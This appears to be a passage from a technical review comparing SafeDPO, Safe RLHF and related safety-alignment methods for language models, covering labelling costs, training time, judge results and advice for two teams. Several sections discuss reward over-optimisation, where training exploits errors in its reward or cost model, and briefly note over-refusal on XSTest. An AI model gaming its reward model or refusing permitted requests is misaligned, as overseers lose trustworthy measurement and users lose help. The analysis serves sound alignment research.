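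The methods differ less in the labels they need. Safe RLHF uses four human judgements for each pair of responses: which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. SafeDPO does not need the safety comparison, which Kim and colleagues say is sometimes hard to collect.

A developer gathering new data for SafeDPO could save more than that. SafeDPO uses the helpfulness comparison only when both responses are safe, so annotators could label safety first and then compare helpfulness only for the safe–safe pairs. If 41% of pairs were safe–safe, as in Safe RLHF's first round, this would take about 2.4 judgements per pair instead of 4.

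Safe RLHF has an advantage in control because the developer sets a limit on average harm and training adjusts λ to meet it, although the limit is in the units of one particular cost model. SafeDPO has no equivalent setting in theory, since changing Δ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. P-SACPO takes the least compute to adjust, because a new mixture requires no training.

### Training time

Kim and colleagues timed SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on a machine with 16 A100 processors:

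| Stage | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | – | 1,121 seconds |
| Cost model | – | 1,122 seconds |
| Policy | 1,388 seconds | 32,957 seconds |
| Total | 23 minutes | 9 hours 47 minutes |

Safe RLHF's total time is 25.4 times that of the direct method. The ratio would still be 24 for a developer who already had both scoring models, because the PPO stage accounts for 94% of Safe RLHF's time.

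The ratio depends on this set-up. Kim and colleagues cut Safe RLHF's batch size to 8 because larger batches ran out of memory, and small batches make text generation less efficient. Faster generation software would also narrow the gap, but counting the time spent on hyperparameter search, which the timings exclude, would probably widen it. Beyond what DPO requires, Kim and colleagues list one hyperparameter for SafeDPO and eight for Safe RLHF, including the critics' learning rate and the starting value of λ.

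For a 7B model, the difference in cost is small. SafeDPO used about 6 processor-hours and Safe RLHF about 156, which at an assumed $2 an hour is $12 against $313. Kim and colleagues paid their annotators £9 an hour. At that rate, labelling 30,000 new pairs would cost £4,500 if each pair took a minute. A team that buys new labels may therefore spend far more on annotation than on PPO. Speed matters more to a team that has little hardware, wants to repeat the experiment many times or plans to train a much larger model.

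### The human study

In the human study described earlier, the five annotators also rated Safe RLHF's answers to the same 100 questions:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, the starting model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

SafeDPO's lead of 1.1 percentage points in safety is well within sampling error. With 200 responses per method, the 95% confidence interval runs from SafeDPO being 3.6 points less safe to 5.8 points safer. Even if all 1,000 ratings of each method were independent, the margin of error would be 2.1 points, which is still larger than the lead. The study would have needed roughly 7,600 responses per method to reliably detect a true difference of this size. The result makes a large difference in safety unlikely, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally safe.

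The automated judges gave SafeDPO a clearer lead. The Safe RLHF project's "unified" cost model rated only SafeDPO's answer safe on 72 of 798 test prompts, and only Safe RLHF's on 9. This gap of 7.9 points is outside the range that the human study suggests. GPT-4 rated only SafeDPO's answer safe on 27 prompts and only Safe RLHF's on none, a gap of 3.4 points that fits the human results better. The cost model may exaggerate SafeDPO's advantage, although the human study's 100 questions are too few to be sure.

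The annotators rated the least safe model the most helpful because their instructions counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful. The public dataset's labels follow a different rule, so a reward model trained on such labels ranked SFT below both safety-trained models.

A developer would care more about how often an answer was both safe and helpful. The published totals put that share between 30% and 43% for SFT, between 43% and 50% for Safe RLHF, and between 44% and 50% for SafeDPO. Safety training therefore probably made such answers somewhat more common, even though the overall helpfulness rating fell by more than a third. At least 44% of SFT's ratings must have been for answers judged both helpful and unsafe, which safety training is supposed to remove.

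### When the judge resembles the training models

Safe RLHF has a large lead in helpfulness under the v1.0 judges, which closely resemble the models used to train it, but loses that lead under other judges. The table below gives helpfulness scores from both reward models, scaled so that SFT is 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness is 10. Each cell gives Safe RLHF's score, then SafeDPO's.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Share of safe answers |
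|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 models | 21.0 / 2.5 | 11.8 / 7.7 | 91.3% / 96.0% |
| Unified models | 4.2 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 6.0 | 89.0% / 96.9% |
| GPT-4, scores out of 10 | 7.7 / 8.1 | 9.6 / 9.9 | 96.6% / 100% |

Safe RLHF's helpfulness score falls by about 17 points when the judge changes, while the scores for DPO-HARMLESS and DPO-SAFEBETTER change by less than a point and SafeDPO's by about two. If a general difference between the two reward models explained the drop, the other methods' scores would have changed more. The drop is strong evidence of over-optimisation in Safe RLHF, meaning that training raised the score from one reward model by more than it improved the answers.

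The effect is mostly on helpfulness and average harmlessness. Safe RLHF's share of safe answers changes by only 2 points and was lower than SafeDPO's even under the v1.0 judge. PPO probably improved the scores of many already safe answers under its own cost model, which raises average harmlessness without making any unsafe answer safe.

SafeDPO's lead under the unified models is better established for safety than for helpfulness. Over three training runs, the average cost was −6.2 for SafeDPO (standard error 0.13) and −2.7 for Safe RLHF (standard error 0.63). This difference is more than five times its standard error. SafeDPO's lead in helpfulness, 4.4 against 3.2, is only about twice its standard error, which isn't convincing with three runs. Safe RLHF also varied more from run to run.

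The unified models, which Kim and colleagues call independent, come from the same project as the v1.0 models and SafeDPO's training dataset. They are independent enough to reveal Safe RLHF's over-optimisation, but they may still favour SafeDPO's answers. GPT-4 has no link to that project, though it tends to give harmful answers lower helpfulness scores. The results support the claim that Safe RLHF's large lead is an artefact of the v1.0 judges, but they don't show that SafeDPO is more helpful.

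Judges from outside the Safe RLHF project would make a fairer comparison. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) measures how often harmful prompts succeed, using GPT-4 and, on SORRY-Bench, the benchmark's own classifier. Its baselines include Safe RLHF, MoCAN, PeCAN and BFPO but not SafeDPO, so it can't settle this dispute.

### Beaver-v3 against PD-DPO

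Du and colleagues compared their method, PD-DPO, and several other direct methods with the released Beaver-v3 model. On PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the v1.0 reward and cost models scored Beaver-v3 above PD-DPO. Overlap between these judges and Beaver-v3's training could explain part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because GPT-4 also ranked Beaver-v3 higher. The result is more credible because it is unfavourable to Du and colleagues' own method.

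The GPT-4 result mainly supports the claim that Beaver-v3 is safer. In this test, the models' helpfulness and harmlessness scores rose together, and Du and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 rated safer models as more helpful.

PD-DPO did better than Beaver-v3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so Beaver-v3's advantage may be limited to prompts like those used to train it. The v1.0 models also scored the TruthfulQA answers, for reward and cost, not truth.

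The comparison shows that the complete Safe RLHF process can beat a direct method that has only old data, but not whether PPO is a better algorithm. Beaver-v3 was trained over three rounds in which people labelled about 95,000 pairs in total, many containing responses from earlier Beaver models. PD-DPO used about 27,000 entries from a fixed dataset. The larger and fresher dataset would probably have produced a better model even with the same training loss. Safe RLHF also required more hardware, with eight 80 GB processors for Beaver-v3 and one 96 GB processor for PD-DPO with a fixed λ.

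Du and colleagues also found SafeDPO much weaker than PD-DPO, which they attribute to inefficient learning from the safety data. But their version of SafeDPO differed from the original. They skipped the supervised fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF that Kim and colleagues had carried out first, so that the methods would have a common starting point. They kept the original learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is one-thirtieth of the rate they used for PD-DPO. At that rate, SafeDPO may not have moved far enough from Alpaca-7B, so the result is weak evidence of how well SafeDPO works as its developers use it.

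The most useful experiment would be to train SafeDPO and PPO with the same three rounds of new labels, each collected on the model's own responses. This comparison would separate the benefit of the algorithm from the benefit of the data.

### The best case for direct training

Direct training lets a team run more experiments. In the time one Safe RLHF run takes, the team could train 25 SafeDPO models, enough to test five margins on five versions of the dataset. Mislabelled pairs, the mix of pair types and the wording of refusals all have large effects on the result, so a better version of the dataset may improve the model more than a better optimiser would.

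Direct methods also avoid some of RLHF's failures. *Suan* cites reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model, as one reason to prefer them. *VRM* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, adds two other drawbacks of RLHF, the number of settings and the overhead of repeated sampling. SafeDPO has no reward model to exploit, and its smaller variation between runs suggests its training is more predictable. It can still learn mistakes in its labels, and C-DPO and MoCAN, which relabel their data with reward and cost models, can inherit those models' errors.

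In the human study, people saw no clear difference between the two methods on the same fixed data, so most developers working with fixed data would have little reason to use PPO. The main reservation is SafeDPO's higher rate of over-refusal on XSTest.

### The best case for constrained RLHF

The case for constrained RLHF is stronger when a model keeps changing and a developer can keep judging its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies training on another model's responses as the main limitation of standard DPO. In their 2025 preprint, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that SafeDPO is designed for fixed data and may be inefficient when new data arrive during training.

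Fixed data may also become less useful as models improve. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests whether models that accept images can foresee harmful consequences that aren't stated in a request. Training on fixed preference data helped more with openly malicious requests than with hidden consequences, and the gains shrank as the models grew. On Qwen3-VL this training made results worse, while a written set of safety principles produced a gain of 50.8%. The experiment shows a limit of fixed data, but it doesn't show that PPO would overcome that limit, because the alternative tested was written guidance.

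Newer algorithms have weakened the memory argument against reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) summarises, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and their average score replaces the critic's estimate. If four responses score 2, 1, −1 and −6 on r − λc, subtracting their average of −1 gives advantages of 3, 2, 0 and −5. Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last one less likely.

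A constrained version of GRPO would need no critics. By the earlier estimate for 7B models, removing both critics would cut Safe RLHF's memory from about 380 GB to 154 GB, compared with 126 GB for DPO. The gap in training time would remain, because the policy still has to generate new responses throughout training.

### Fresh samples with a DPO loss

Fresh data don't require PPO or GRPO. Online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, repeats four steps:

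1. Generate several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Take a DPO training step on these pairs.

It doesn't need a critic, but unlike plain DPO, it needs a scoring model. A developer could add a safety constraint by scoring with r − λc, or by having a classifier label the responses and applying SafeDPO's rules to them. Generating the text would then remove much of SafeDPO's speed advantage. Generating new pairs a few times, instead of at every step, would preserve more of that advantage.

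All of these methods learn less as the model becomes safer. If the model answers a prompt unsafely 5% of the time, a group of eight samples has a 34% chance of including at least one unsafe answer. At a rate of 1%, the chance falls to 8%. The remaining groups contain only safe answers, often several versions of the same refusal. In GRPO, a group whose responses all have the same score gives no training signal, a problem called advantage collapse. In online DPO, training on pairs of similar refusals risks the likelihood displacement described earlier. A developer therefore needs to keep finding prompts on which the current model still fails, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds of Safe RLHF.

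### What developers report using

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO for safety training on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, none of which stopped the model complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts, which puts its true refusal rate below about 17% with 95% confidence. The developers then switched to supervised fine-tuning on safety examples.

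Their explanation is that DPO's metrics compare the probabilities of two complete, recorded responses. When the model generates text freely, its behaviour depends heavily on the first token, which may stay the same even as the gap between those probabilities grows.

The three attempts used plain DPO on a model of about 1 billion parameters, and other teams have had better results. For example, Alami and colleagues used preference losses to raise Falcon 11B's safety score above 99%. One small project can't show what the largest laboratories do, but its results are a good reason to include supervised fine-tuning in any comparison.

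*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) studies reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It compares six methods based on supervised fine-tuning against DPO, GRPO, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and measures safety, reasoning and over-refusal.

### A choice for two teams

A team with 27,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness and safety, one 80 GB GPU and no annotation budget should use SafeDPO. Updating every weight of a 7B model would take more than 80 GB of memory, so the team should use LoRA, as Liu and colleagues did for C-DPO. The frozen original weights can then also serve as the reference model.

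Going by Kim and colleagues' timings, one run would take about 6 hours, and four runs with margins of 0, 2, 5 and 10 would take about a day. LoRA and the different hardware would change these figures somewhat. One Safe RLHF run would take six and a half days, even if all its networks fitted on the processor.

Before training, the team should count its mixed pairs and reread a sample of the labels. It should also fine-tune one model on the safe responses alone as a low-compute baseline. After each run, it should sample new answers to dangerous and harmless prompts outside the training data and score them with a judge that did not produce the labels. If several margins meet the safety target, the one with the least over-refusal is the best choice. If none does, writing safe answers for the prompts that SafeDPO dropped is likely to help more than raising the margin again.

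The other team has several eight-processor machines, annotators who label new responses every month, and a cost model that predicts those labels well. Constrained RLHF is a reasonable choice here, but the team should train a SafeDPO model first. Training it takes about 4% as long as the PPO stage and gives the team a baseline that the constrained RLHF model has to beat.

For the constrained run, the team could use the predicted safety label as the cost and limit the share of unsafe answers to 1%, so that very safe answers can't offset harmful ones. After each round, people should relabel about 300 of the answers the cost model classified as safe. If they find more than a few unsafe answers, the team should retrain the cost model before continuing, because further reinforcement learning would exploit its errors.

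The team should also retrain SafeDPO on each month's labels and have people compare it with the constrained model without knowing which is which. If the constrained model is neither safer nor more useful after two or three rounds, the team can stop using PPO and spend the money on labels.
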